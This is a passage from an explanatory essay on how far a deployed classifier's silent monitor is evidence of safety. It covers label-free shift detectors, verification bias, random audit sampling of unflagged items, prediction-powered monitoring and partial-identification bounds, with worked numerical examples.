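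Without labels, the monitor can count the selected cases but not the wrong selections, so it uses their share in the source data, on the assumption that this share doesn't grow. It raises an alarm when the right-hand side, minus a margin for chance, exceeds an upper bound on the source level plus a tolerance. Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on their own test shifts. It held in about half of them, and where it failed, the share often grew by less than one percentage point.

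They ran two large comparisons. In the first, they removed part of the training data for models of house prices, bicycle hire, credit risk and health, and then gradually brought back the kinds of cases the models had not been trained on. In the second, they trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from single US states and applied them to other states and later years.

| Test | Version | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
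|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Selected cases | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Artificial shifts | Predicted errors put in directly | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| US census data | Selected cases | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| US census data | Predicted errors put in directly | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The last column is a share of alarms, not of harmless periods, so it is not the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate has little effect on the update, though. For any rate up to 0.15, silence from a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.83 reduces a 10% probability of harm to about 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.48 and a low false-alarm rate, the probability falls only to about 5.5%. Silence from the same method is therefore much weaker reassurance on natural shifts than on artificial ones.

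Both detection rates depend on which shifts count as harmful. In the artificial tests, a shift counted only if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The 0.83 rate therefore excludes harm too slight or too brief for the labeled version to detect, and it measures how well the estimator replaces labels rather than how often the monitor detects harm. The census figure has the opposite bias because any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful, so some of the missed 52% may have been trivial.

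The inequality also leaves out high-error cases that the estimator fails to select. If a new attack produces only such cases, none of them are counted.

### Watching for disagreement between models

A different approach uses disagreement between models. Many models can fit the same training data about equally well, and they mostly agree on familiar inputs. Where they disagree, the training data did not determine the answer, and the deployed classifier may well be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a monitor on this idea, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

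D3M gives the classifier a final layer that represents a distribution of plausible outputs. The classifier's prediction is based on the average of that distribution, and random draws from it act as alternative models. To calibrate the monitor, Nguyen and colleagues take a batch of held-out inputs, draw 5,000 sets of alternative predictions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier. They repeat this on 1,000 batches to find the normal range of that maximum. In use, the monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the calibration values. If nothing has changed, that should happen about 10% of the time.

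D3M was tested on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from other hospitals, a newly collected set of photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and lymph-node slides from another hospital. The last column below shows the result of the update for the heart-disease records, with a 10% prior and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

| Inputs per batch | Heart disease: detected | Photographs: detected | Lymph-node slides: detected | Probability of harm after silence (heart disease) |
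|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 8.5% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.1% |

With 200 inputs, silence is strong evidence that none of these particular shifts has occurred. With 20, it is very weak evidence on the heart-disease data. The figures are averages over ten trained monitors, which varied a lot. At 50 heart-disease records the standard deviation was 0.33, so an operator, who installs only one monitor, might get one that detects about a third of such batches or one that detects nearly all of them. Nguyen and colleagues counted only monitors whose false-alarm rate on familiar data was below 0.10, and kept training monitors until ten qualified.

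On batches of 50 photographs, three of the rival methods in this experiment detected the shift only 4% of the time, although the permitted false-alarm rate was 10%. If their actual false-alarm rate was near 10%, they were less likely to raise an alarm when there was a shift than when there was none, so their silence was very slight evidence of a shift.

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records of more than 200,000 patients to predict death within 14 days. Accuracy barely changed over the years after training, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the drop.

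Amoukou and colleagues are sceptical of monitors based on disagreement. They tested Detectron, an earlier monitor of this kind, on health data before any shift had begun. It raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 trials with 100 inputs and in 1,493 of 1,700 with 1,000 inputs. Once a shift was present, it detected 96% to 98% of harmful cases, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Silence from such a monitor would be informative but rare. The criticism may not apply to D3M, a different algorithm for which Nguyen and colleagues report much lower false-alarm rates.

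### Guarantees against false alarms and guarantees against misses

All of these methods come with proofs, but readers can easily think the proofs cover more than they do. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that false alarms are rare, and Amoukou and colleagues prove the same if their assumption about wrong selections holds. Neither proof limits how often the monitor misses a harmful change, so a program that never raised an alarm would satisfy both guarantees.

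A limit on false alarms constrains only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If *f* is at most 0.05, the denominator, 1 − *f*, lies between 0.95 and 1, so it barely affects the ratio. The numerator, 1 − *s*, can still be anything from 0 to 1, so the ratio can be anything from 0, which would rule out harm, to about 1.05, which would make harm slightly more likely. The value of silence as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how often the monitor misses harm, although alarm fatigue gives developers a practical reason to concentrate on false alarms.

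Disease surveillance starts from the opposite hypothesis. Meletis and colleagues explain that the analyst presumes the infection is present at or above the design prevalence, and drops that presumption only if the surveillance would very probably have found it. This procedure limits the risk of missing an infection. Some tests for classifiers also start from a presumption of harm, but they need labels.

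Of the three monitors, only D3M has a proof that limits misses as well. Nguyen and colleagues show that, with enough training data and large enough batches, an idealised version detects a harmful shift with a probability as close to 1 as the operator likes. The proof has several conditions:

- The classifier sorts inputs into two categories.
- The shift is a covariate shift.
- The highest disagreement that any well-fitting alternative model can reach is greater on the new inputs than on the old ones.
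- The classifier was accurate to begin with. The batch size in the proof depends on how far the increase in some alternative model's disagreement exceeds twice the classifier's original error rate.

For a classifier that started with a 5% error rate, disagreement must therefore rise by more than ten percentage points. The required batch size grows with the inverse square of the excess over ten points, so a rise of 15 points needs about four times as many inputs as a rise of 20. The proof gives this growth rate but no actual batch size, so an operator can't use it to calculate the sensitivity of a particular monitor.

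Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the third condition fails, the monitor's sensitivity is at most a fixed multiple of its false-alarm rate, whatever the sample size. A monitor with a low false-alarm rate would then miss nearly every harmful shift of this kind, so its silence would be almost no evidence of safety. They advise training a more accurate classifier, which makes the condition less likely to fail.

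The second condition excludes concept drift, and no refinement of the method would change that. If only the correct labels change, a monitor that uses only inputs and a fixed model's responses to them raises alarms as often as it would if nothing had changed. Its sensitivity therefore equals its false-alarm rate, and the likelihood ratio of silence is 1. This applies to both D3M and Amoukou and colleagues' monitor. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can detect such a change because it uses labels.

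The proof about false alarms in D3M also covers only shifts that leave disagreement low, not all harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues state a condition under which greater disagreement implies greater error, but it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the maximum difference between the old and new input distributions. Disagreement can't rise by more than that maximum, so no actual shift meets the condition. This matters less for interpreting silence, which depends on the converse, that greater error implies greater disagreement. The converse holds if the correct labels stay the same and the true labelling rule is among the models under consideration.

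The idealised version of the monitor searches all well-fitting alternative models for the one that disagrees most, which is not feasible for a large network. The version an operator could install samples alternative models at random, and some of them may not fit the training data well. The evidence about this version's misses is therefore the measured detection rates, which come from a handful of datasets and from monitors that had already passed a false-alarm check.

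## The view that silent traffic is missing data and must be sampled

An operator who treats silence as evidence of safety relies on detection rates from test datasets and injected attacks, not from the traffic being monitored. Statisticians who evaluate medical tests have worked on a similar problem for decades, and they treat it as one of missing data. Here the missing data are the true labels of the traffic in a silent period. To find out how much harm got through, the operator has to label a random sample of that traffic.

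### Why checking only the positives is not enough

Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. They recommend a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, only to men whose level exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008), this leaves little information about whether men below the threshold have cancer.

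Suppose a hospital biopsies 100 men above the threshold and finds 30 cancers. It then knows that 30% of its positive results are correct. The test's sensitivity is 30 / (30 + *x*), where *x* is the number of cancers among the men below the threshold. If *x* is 0, the sensitivity is 1, and if *x* is 270, it is 0.1. More biopsies above the threshold would not reveal *x*, because all the missed cancers are below it.

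Content filters and monitors have the same problem. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), on the records that platforms keep, states that a filter's recall cannot be measured without finding violations among the items left up. For a monitor, the alarm corresponds to the positive test and the audit to the biopsy. An operator who audits only after alarms learns what share of alarms were genuine, but not what share of harmful changes raised one. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the first figure is unbiased only if the test result alone decides who gets checked, so an operator who skips alarms that look trivial will bias it.

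Begg and Greenes described this verification bias in 1983 and proposed a correction that is still widely used. Cronin and Vickers illustrate it with an imaginary cancer-screening programme in which some patients with normal scans also have a biopsy.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the missed cancers are badly underrepresented. Begg and Greenes apply the cancer rate in each biopsied group to everyone with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two-thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (one-eighth). The corrected sensitivity is 67/117,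 or 57%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients with a normal scan, rises from 58% to 91%.

Corrections to real data can also be large. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examined a breast cancer test that uses cells drawn through a thin needle. The same correction lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

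The correction works only if, among patients with normal scans, those who had biopsies resemble those who did not. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) defines labels as missing at random if their absence depends only on the test result and other facts the analyst has recorded. Labels are missing not at random if their absence still depends on the true outcome after the analyst accounts for those facts.

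Suppose a company wants to know how much spam its filter delivers. If it checks every fiftieth delivered message, the unchecked messages should be much like the checked ones. If it checks only the messages people complain about, the unchecked messages will be different, because people complain about spam and not about genuine mail. If it received ten complaints, all justified, the Begg and Greenes correction would imply that every delivered message was spam. Counting only those ten as misses would underestimate the spam, because most people delete it without telling anyone.

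Under alarm-triggered labelling, whether a stretch of traffic gets labels depends only on whether there was an alarm. Alarms are on record, so the labels are technically missing at random. The correction for missing data still fails, because it needs a harm rate from at least some silent traffic and there are no labels from which to calculate one. For the correction to work, every item must have some chance of being labelled, and the analyst must know or be able to estimate that chance. An operator who draws a random sample sets the chance and so knows it exactly.

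### An example with 20,000 items

A classifier processes 20,000 items and flags 1,000. Reviewers label all the flagged items and find that 800 are harmful. They also label 300 of the 19,000 unflagged items, chosen at random, and find 3 harmful ones. Someone who pools the labels will report a sensitivity of 800/803, or 0.996.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each labeled item as 1 divided by its chance of being labeled. Flagged items were certain to be labeled, so each counts once. Unflagged items each had a 300 in 19,000 chance, so each one that was labeled counts as 63.3 items.

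| | Items | Labeled | Harmful among labeled | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Unflagged | 19,000 | 300 | 3 | 63.3 | 190 |

The estimated sensitivity is 800/990, or 0.81. The classifier misses about one harmful item in five, where the pooled figure suggested one in 270.

The estimate rests on three items, so it needs an interval. The harm rate in the sample is 0.01, and its standard error is

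√[(1 − 300/19,000) × 0.01 × 0.99 / 299] = 0.0057

The first factor is a small correction for sampling without replacement from a finite batch. Multiplying by 19,000 gives a standard error of 108 misses for the estimate of 190. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side would run from −23 to 403 misses, but the number of misses cannot be negative. The solution is to use the logarithm of the odds, ln(800/190) = 1.44, whose standard error is 108/190 = 0.57. This gives an interval from 0.32 to 2.56, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 0.58 and 0.93, or between about 60 and 580 misses. The interval excludes a sensitivity of 0.996, but it is too wide to show whether the classifier is good or poor.

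The same arithmetic applies to whole periods. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 4 of the 52 weeks in a year, and audits confirm a harmful change in three of those four. The operator also audits 8 of the 48 silent weeks, chosen at random, and finds a harmful change in one. Because the operator audited one in six silent weeks, that week counts as six, and the monitor's estimated sensitivity is 3/9. Without the audits of silent weeks, the operator would know only that three of the four alarms were genuine.

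### When the sample contains no misses

If none of the 300 items had been harmful, the weighted estimates would be zero misses and a sensitivity of 1. The standard error would also be zero, which is wrong because 300 items can't rule out harm in the other 18,700.

To find a sensible limit, suppose that a share *p* of unflagged items is harmful. The chance of finding none in *n* random items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample is the one at which this chance is 5%:

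(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. With 300 items the limit is 1%, or 190 of the 19,000, and the sensitivity could be as low as 0.81. Finding no misses in 300 items therefore supports an upper limit of 1% on misses in the silent traffic, but not a claim that the classifier catches nearly everything.

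Published medical studies have made that kind of claim. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the examined women who had tested negative had the disease. If one of them had been found to have it, the figure would have been 70%.

### Testing the method where the truth is known

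*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) develops this design for algorithms that search electronic health records (EHR) for patients with a given condition. Reviewers read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. The paper uses the weighted estimator and the interval given above. When the sample contains no misses, it uses an exact upper limit that is slightly more cautious than the rule of three. In the 20,000-item example, this limit is 230 misses instead of 190.

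They tested the design on simulated groups of 3,000 patients, with 150 to 400 reviews of unflagged patients and 2,000 repetitions in each of 162 scenarios. On average, pooling the reviewed charts without weights overestimated sensitivity by 0.129 and underestimated specificity by 0.381. The weighted estimate of sensitivity was only about 0.005 too high, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. But the intervals were wide, averaging 0.228, so a typical one might run from 0.70 to 0.93.

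Tang and colleagues also simulated labels missing not at random. Within groups of similar predicted risk, they made the odds of review 1.2 times as high for patients who had the condition. Even this mild preference lowered the sensitivity estimates and made the intervals miss the true value more often. A reviewer who picks the more suspicious-looking items from a supposedly random list would cause similar errors.

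They then applied the design to breast cancer recurrence. Reviewers had read the records of all 3,336 patients, so the researchers could draw repeated samples and compare each estimate with the true value. Within three years of diagnosis, the cancer returned in 108 of 2,503 patients, and the algorithm caught 63% of these cases. The estimates from samples of 125 unflagged patients averaged 65.5%, with a typical error of 13.6 percentage points. The error is large because the algorithm missed only about 40 patients among more than 2,300 it had not flagged, so a sample of 125 contained about two of them.

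The design depends on correct and complete chart review, which is a strong assumption for a disease that takes years to return. The study required records covering the full period only for patients without a recurrence, which probably makes recurrence look more common than it was. This matters for judging how good the algorithm is, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the samples and the full data.

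### The number of misses found

Cronin and Vickers were more pessimistic about such corrections. They simulated 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had a disease, and a test with an AUC of 0.750. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) About 10% of the people, mostly those with high scores, had their diagnosis verified. The researchers then corrected for verification bias.

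They did this five times with the same 5,000 people. Each time, the verified group included between zero and four sick people with below-median scores, and the corrected AUC was 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790. The same test could look almost useless or very good, depending on who happened to have a biopsy. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

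Verifying more people helped, and with 60% verified the intervals were right 93% of the time. However, Cronin and Vickers showed that how the checks were spread mattered more than how many there were. In a further simulation they again verified 10% of people but spread the checks more evenly, from about 6% of those with the lowest scores to 14% of those with the highest, and the intervals were also right 93% of the time. When they verified 60% but almost nobody with a low score, the figure fell to 67%. An operator who labels only suspicious items has much the same problem.

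A larger random sample is the simplest remedy. If the reviewers in the 20,000-item example labeled 3,000 unflagged items and found 30 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 0.81, but the interval would narrow to 0.75 to 0.85.

A stratified sample can give a more precise estimate with the same number of labels. Suppose 1,900 of the 19,000 items have borderline classifier scores, and these include 152 of the 190 misses. The best way to divide 300 labels, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of harm within it. Here, the borderline items get 117 labels and the rest get 183. Each labeled borderline item then counts as 16 items, and each of the others counts as 93. The standard error falls from 108 misses to 75, which would take about 600 labels without stratification.

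That example assumes that the operator knows where the misses are. Tang and colleagues used a pilot sample to find out. Stratifying reduced the error by only about 4% in their simulations when the risk score was informative, and it gave no consistent benefit on the breast cancer data. A classifier's scores may be least helpful for the misses that matter most, since a harmful item that the classifier scores as safe with high confidence will be in the group that gets few labels. The operator should therefore keep labelling some items from every group.

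### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A second model can judge far more items than people can, but its mistakes would bias the estimate. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of true labels to measure that bias and subtract it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built a monitor on this principle. In its simplest form the estimate is

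error rate = predicted rate on unlabeled items + (true rate − predicted rate) on labeled items

Suppose the second model estimates the classifier's error rate at 3.0% on a large unlabeled batch. On the labeled items, it predicts 2.8% but the true rate is 4.0%. The corrected estimate is then 3.0 + (4.0 − 2.8) = 4.2%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, because the labeled items show the model's average mistake. If the model is good, its predictions closely match the true errors, and a few labels are enough to measure the difference. Zhang and colleagues also multiply the predictions by a weight calculated from earlier data. The weight shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative.

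The monitor uses the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test but replaces the plain average of the labels with this estimate. Zhang and colleagues gave it one labeled and 15 unlabeled items at each step. They compared it with the original test, which used only the labeled items. In the image experiment, they also compared it with a monitor that used no labels.

| Experiment | Error passes the limit | Alarm, labels and predictions | Alarm, labels only | Alarm, no labels |
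|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | step 600 | step 760 | step 800 | none |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | step 500 | step 530 | not reported |

The predictions shortened the delay by a fifth in the first experiment and by about an eighth in the second. A better second model helped more. With GPT-4.1 judging the language model's answers, the alarm came at about step 450, and the delay after the error rate passed the limit was a third shorter than with labels alone. These gains are useful but modest, and the monitor still relies mostly on the labels. The result in the first row is more striking, because the monitor without labels raised no alarm throughout a period when the error rate was above the limit.

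As with the original test, the guarantee covers only false alarms, and a long record of good performance delays the alarm. To reduce the delay, GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements the method, suggests averaging over recent batches only. The alarm rule does not use an upper limit on the error rate, but the operator could compute one from the labels and predictions and say, after a month without alarms, how high the error rate might have been.

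The method requires at least one true label at every step. Using a model instead of people to label the random sample can work if people check the model. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched 5,018,079 police reports of Texas road crashes for mentions of a pregnant person. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, of which a model confirmed 5,333. The model also read 499,306 of the unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed. After corrections for both kinds of error, the total was 5,467, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577, so the keyword search had missed very little.

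That result depends on an exceptionally accurate model. Human reviewers of a stratified sample put its specificity at 1.000 to three decimal places. Wrongly finding a pregnancy in one of every 10,000 unflagged reports would have added about 500 false cases across the five million. When harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate can account for most of the apparent misses. In the 20,000-item example, a judge that wrongly marked 1% of harmless items as harmful would raise the estimated misses from 190 to almost 380.

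### Platforms that sample what users see

Some of the largest operators of classifiers already sample unflagged traffic. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) describes how the company samples the content people see and labels it to measure how much breaks the rules. Prevalence is the share of all views that went to violating content. Meta compares measuring it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

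The company adopted prevalence because its other figures could not measure what its systems had missed. Of the hate speech it removed in 2021, its own systems found over 97% before any user reported it. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges that this rate does not count the misses. The rate resembles the 0.996 in the example above, because hate speech that nobody detected or reported is absent from both the numerator and the denominator.

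Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment at about 8 in every 10,000 views on Facebook and 4 to 5 on Instagram. Meta also estimates precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, from samples of the content it acted on. The samples for the two measures cover both what the systems flagged and what they let through, but they can't be combined to calculate sensitivity because precision counts items and prevalence counts views.

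YouTube's equivalent is the Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company calculates this rate from a sample of video views that reviewers judge. YouTube argues in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that removal time is a poor measure of impact, since a video removed within hours may have reached more people than one that stayed up for days.

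Both companies still publish such reports. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter gambling rules caused a slight rise in the rate in early 2025. A monitor of the videos alone could not have detected this change in what counted as harmful. Meta now includes its figures in its integrity reports, the latest of which covers the first half of 2026. Kieran Maynard's *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent dataset, notes that Meta publishes them voluntarily, so it could stop.

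The samples also have gaps. Meta's *prevalence metric* covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but it doesn't cover private conversations, so the labels for those are still missing.

### Screening programmes that follow up negative results

In cancer screening, researchers can label nearly all the negatives. A woman with a clear mammogram has no biopsy, but if she develops breast cancer before her next screening, her doctors will probably diagnose it and a cancer registry will record it. Researchers who link screening records to the registry can count these interval cancers as possible misses.

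Many studies don't do this. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes, covering about a million examinations. They found that seven had linked negative results to a regional or national registry, while six reported only the cancers that screening had found. They call verification bias the main limitation of this evidence. (Elsewhere the review says that 11 of the 13 included interval cancers, which is hard to reconcile with the count of seven.)

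Screening with AI found as many cancers as conventional reading (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.07). This comparison doesn't require counting the missed cancers, because if two methods examine the same women, the total number of cancers is the same for both, and the ratio of cancers found equals the ratio of sensitivities. But both methods could be finding 90% of cancers, or 60%, and only follow-up of the negatives can show which. Similarly, a company that replaces one classifier with another and sees the same number of confirmed detections knows how the two compare, but not what share of cases either one catches.

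Registry linkage avoids sampling error, but it takes years and introduces other errors. A cancer that began after the mammogram counts as a miss even though there was nothing to see, and a slow-growing cancer that nobody has diagnosed yet counts as a correct negative.

### The cost of enough labels

The obvious objection is the scarcity of labels. How many a random sample needs depends on how rare harm is among unflagged items and how precise the answer must be. To estimate a rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with 95% confidence, takes roughly

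*n* = (1.96 / *r*)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Aim | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one harmful item | 300 | 3,000 |
| An estimate to within half of the true rate | 1,500 | 15,400 |
| An estimate to within a fifth of the true rate | 9,500 | 96,000 |

At a minute per item, 1,500 labels take 25 hours and 96,000 take 1,600 hours, nearly a working year for one person. At the rate of bullying Meta reported for Facebook, an estimate accurate to within a fifth would need about 120,000 labels. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about software that scans records of AI agents at work. Only labeled violations help measure a scanner's sensitivity, and random sampling produces few of them when they are rare.

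The objection is therefore strong when the goal is a precise estimate of very rare harm, but much weaker when a rough upper limit is enough. The required sample hardly depends on the amount of traffic, so a service with a million items a day needs about as many labels as one with 20,000. Sandoval and Topcu's system used a median of 600 labels for each attack it dealt with. If an operator labeled 600 random unflagged items and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.5% on the harm rate.

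Spreading the labels over time can also hide a sudden rise in harm. An operator who labels 100 unflagged items a day will have 3,000 after a month. If none is harmful, that is enough for a clearance at 0.1%, but the limit applies to the month's average. If the harm rate jumped to 1% on the last day, that day's sample would still have a 37% chance of containing no harmful items. A monitor that checks every item could react faster, which is a good reason to keep it running alongside the sample.

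Delay is harder to overcome than cost. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make. Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of signals that don't need labels detected every change that affected the inputs but, as expected, missed pure concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't.

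Random sampling can't shorten a blind period. A lender can choose today which loans to follow up, but their labels won't arrive any sooner, and until they do, the lender has to make decisions without them.

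## The view that silence supports only a range of values

A lender who has to decide before the labels arrive can work out the lowest and highest default rates consistent with the records so far, instead of guessing a single rate. The lender can then check whether the decision would be the same at both. Economists call this partial identification. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) traces it to work that Charles Manski published from 1989 onwards on outcomes observed for only some people.

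This approach assumes that each unlabeled item from a silent period could be harmful or harmless, and reports the full range of error rates that could result. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to state and defend an assumption.

Researchers who study prediction algorithms call this difficulty selective labels, because an earlier decision selects which outcomes anyone sees. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied it in 2017 using bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether that person returns without committing another crime. If the judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done, so nobody can tell whether an algorithm that would have released that person was right.

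### Worst-case limits

Let *q* be the share of items with labels, *h*₁ the harm rate among them, and *h*₀ the harm rate among the rest. The overall harm rate is

*q*·*h*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*h*₀

The labels give *q*, the labeled share of the traffic, and *h*₁, the rate within that share, but *h*₀, the rate in the unlabeled traffic, could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate therefore lies between *q*·*h*₁ and *q*·*h*₁ + (1 − *q*), a range as wide as the unlabeled share.

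Take the earlier example of 20,000 items, in which reviewers found 800 harmful items among the 1,000 that the classifier flagged, but suppose that nobody sampled the other 19,000. Then *q* is 0.05 and *h*₁ is 0.8, so between 4% and 99% of all items are harmful. If *m* is the number of harmful items that the classifier missed, its sensitivity is

800 / (800 + *m*)

With *m* anywhere from 0 to 19,000, the sensitivity lies between 800/19,800, or 0.04, and 1.

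More traffic in the same proportions would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from missing labels, not chance. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the same kind of range for the share of people whom a new policy makes worse off, and describes it as the most anyone could learn from unlimited data.

A monitor's sensitivity has equally wide limits. In the earlier example of a year with three confirmed alarms and 48 silent weeks, if nobody had audited any silent week, the share of harmful weeks the monitor caught could be anywhere from 3 in 51 (if every silent week was harmful) to 100% (if none was).

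### Narrowing the range with stated assumptions

An operator will usually believe something about the unflagged items, and each belief implies a limit on *m*.

| Assumption about the 19,000 unflagged items | Most misses possible | Lowest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,000 | 0.04 |
| No more harmful than the flagged items (80%) | 15,200 | 0.05 |
| At most 10% harmful | 1,900 | 0.30 |
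| At most 2% harmful | 380 | 0.68 |
| At most 1% harmful | 190 | 0.81 |

The second assumption is very safe, since a classifier that violated it would be sorting items backwards, but it barely narrows the range. To get a useful limit, the operator has to assume a specific number. The highest possible sensitivity is 1 in every row because none of these assumptions rules out a classifier that missed nothing.

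Rambachan and colleagues give such assumptions a general form: a cap on how far the outcome rate of unlabeled cases can differ from that of labeled cases with the same recorded features. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants with a certain income and credit history, and 5% of those borrowers default. With no assumption about the rejected 40%, the default rate for the whole group could be from 3% to 43%. If the bank assumes that rejected applicants would default at a rate zero to ten percentage points higher than approved ones, the range shrinks to between 5% and 9%. The cap can come from related evidence, such as whether the rejected applicants defaulted on loans from other lenders.

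The same reasoning applies over time. Suppose an audit shows that at most 1% of unflagged items are harmful, and the operator assumes that this rate rises by at most 0.25 percentage points a week. The upper limit is then 2% after four weeks without an alarm and 4% after twelve. If the classifier still flags items as before, its lowest possible sensitivity falls from 0.81 at the audit to 0.68 and then to 0.51. On this view, the operator becomes less certain as the silence continues, because the last labels are getting older.

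Recorded features can sometimes narrow a range without any assumption about the missing outcomes. Kallus imagines an online experiment in which the click rate is 50% on both the old and new versions of a page. The average effect is zero, but the change might have affected nobody, or it might have stopped up to half of all users from clicking while leading as many others to click. Suppose a recorded feature divides the users into two equal groups, one that clicks 90% of the time on either version and one that clicks 10% of the time. In the first group, only 10% don't click on the new page, so the change can have stopped at most 10% from clicking. In the second, only 10% click on the old page, so the limit is again 10%. The upper limit for all users therefore falls from 50% to 10%.

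This works because each group has outcomes under both versions. Sorting the 19,000 unflagged items by topic or language would not help in the same way, because the items would still be unlabeled and the harm rate for each topic or language could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Using differences between decision-makers

Judges differ in how readily they grant bail, and courts often assign cases to them more or less at random. A lenient judge might release a defendant whom a strict judge would jail, so the lenient judge's cases include labels for kinds of defendants who are unlabeled in the strict judge's cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, lets an algorithm jail more of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's. Rambachan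 and colleagues note that such methods return a single value from the range of possible ones.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, calculate the full range of values that the true rate of harmful cases could take. For each decision-maker, the lower limit is the share of cases that were labeled and harmful, and the upper limit adds the share left unlabeled. Because cases are assigned at random, all the decision-makers see the same mix, so the true rate must lie within all of their ranges, between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

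Suppose a platform sends each item at random to one of two review teams, and each team chooses which of its items to label.

| | Share of items labeled | Labeled and harmful, as a share of all items | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 40% | 6% | 6% to 66% |
| Team B | 90% | 4% | 4% to 14% |
| Both together | | | 6% to 14% |

Team A raises the lower limit by finding more of the harmful items, while Team B reduces the upper limit by labelling more items than Team A.

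To get a single value instead of a range, Chen and colleagues need a further assumption about the private information that decision-makers use. The assumption holds, for example, if the records contain everything that helps predict the outcome, or if private information shifts every decision-maker's chance of granting a label by the same amount. They consider it too strong for many real cases.

An operator could create similar differences by splitting traffic at random between two monitors with different thresholds. If only the more sensitive monitor raises an alarm, the audit of its stream provides labels for traffic like that in the other stream. But if both stay silent, neither stream gets any labels. Each then gives a range from 0 to 1, and combining them doesn't narrow it. In general, Chen and colleagues' formula returns whatever limits the analyst assumed at the start.

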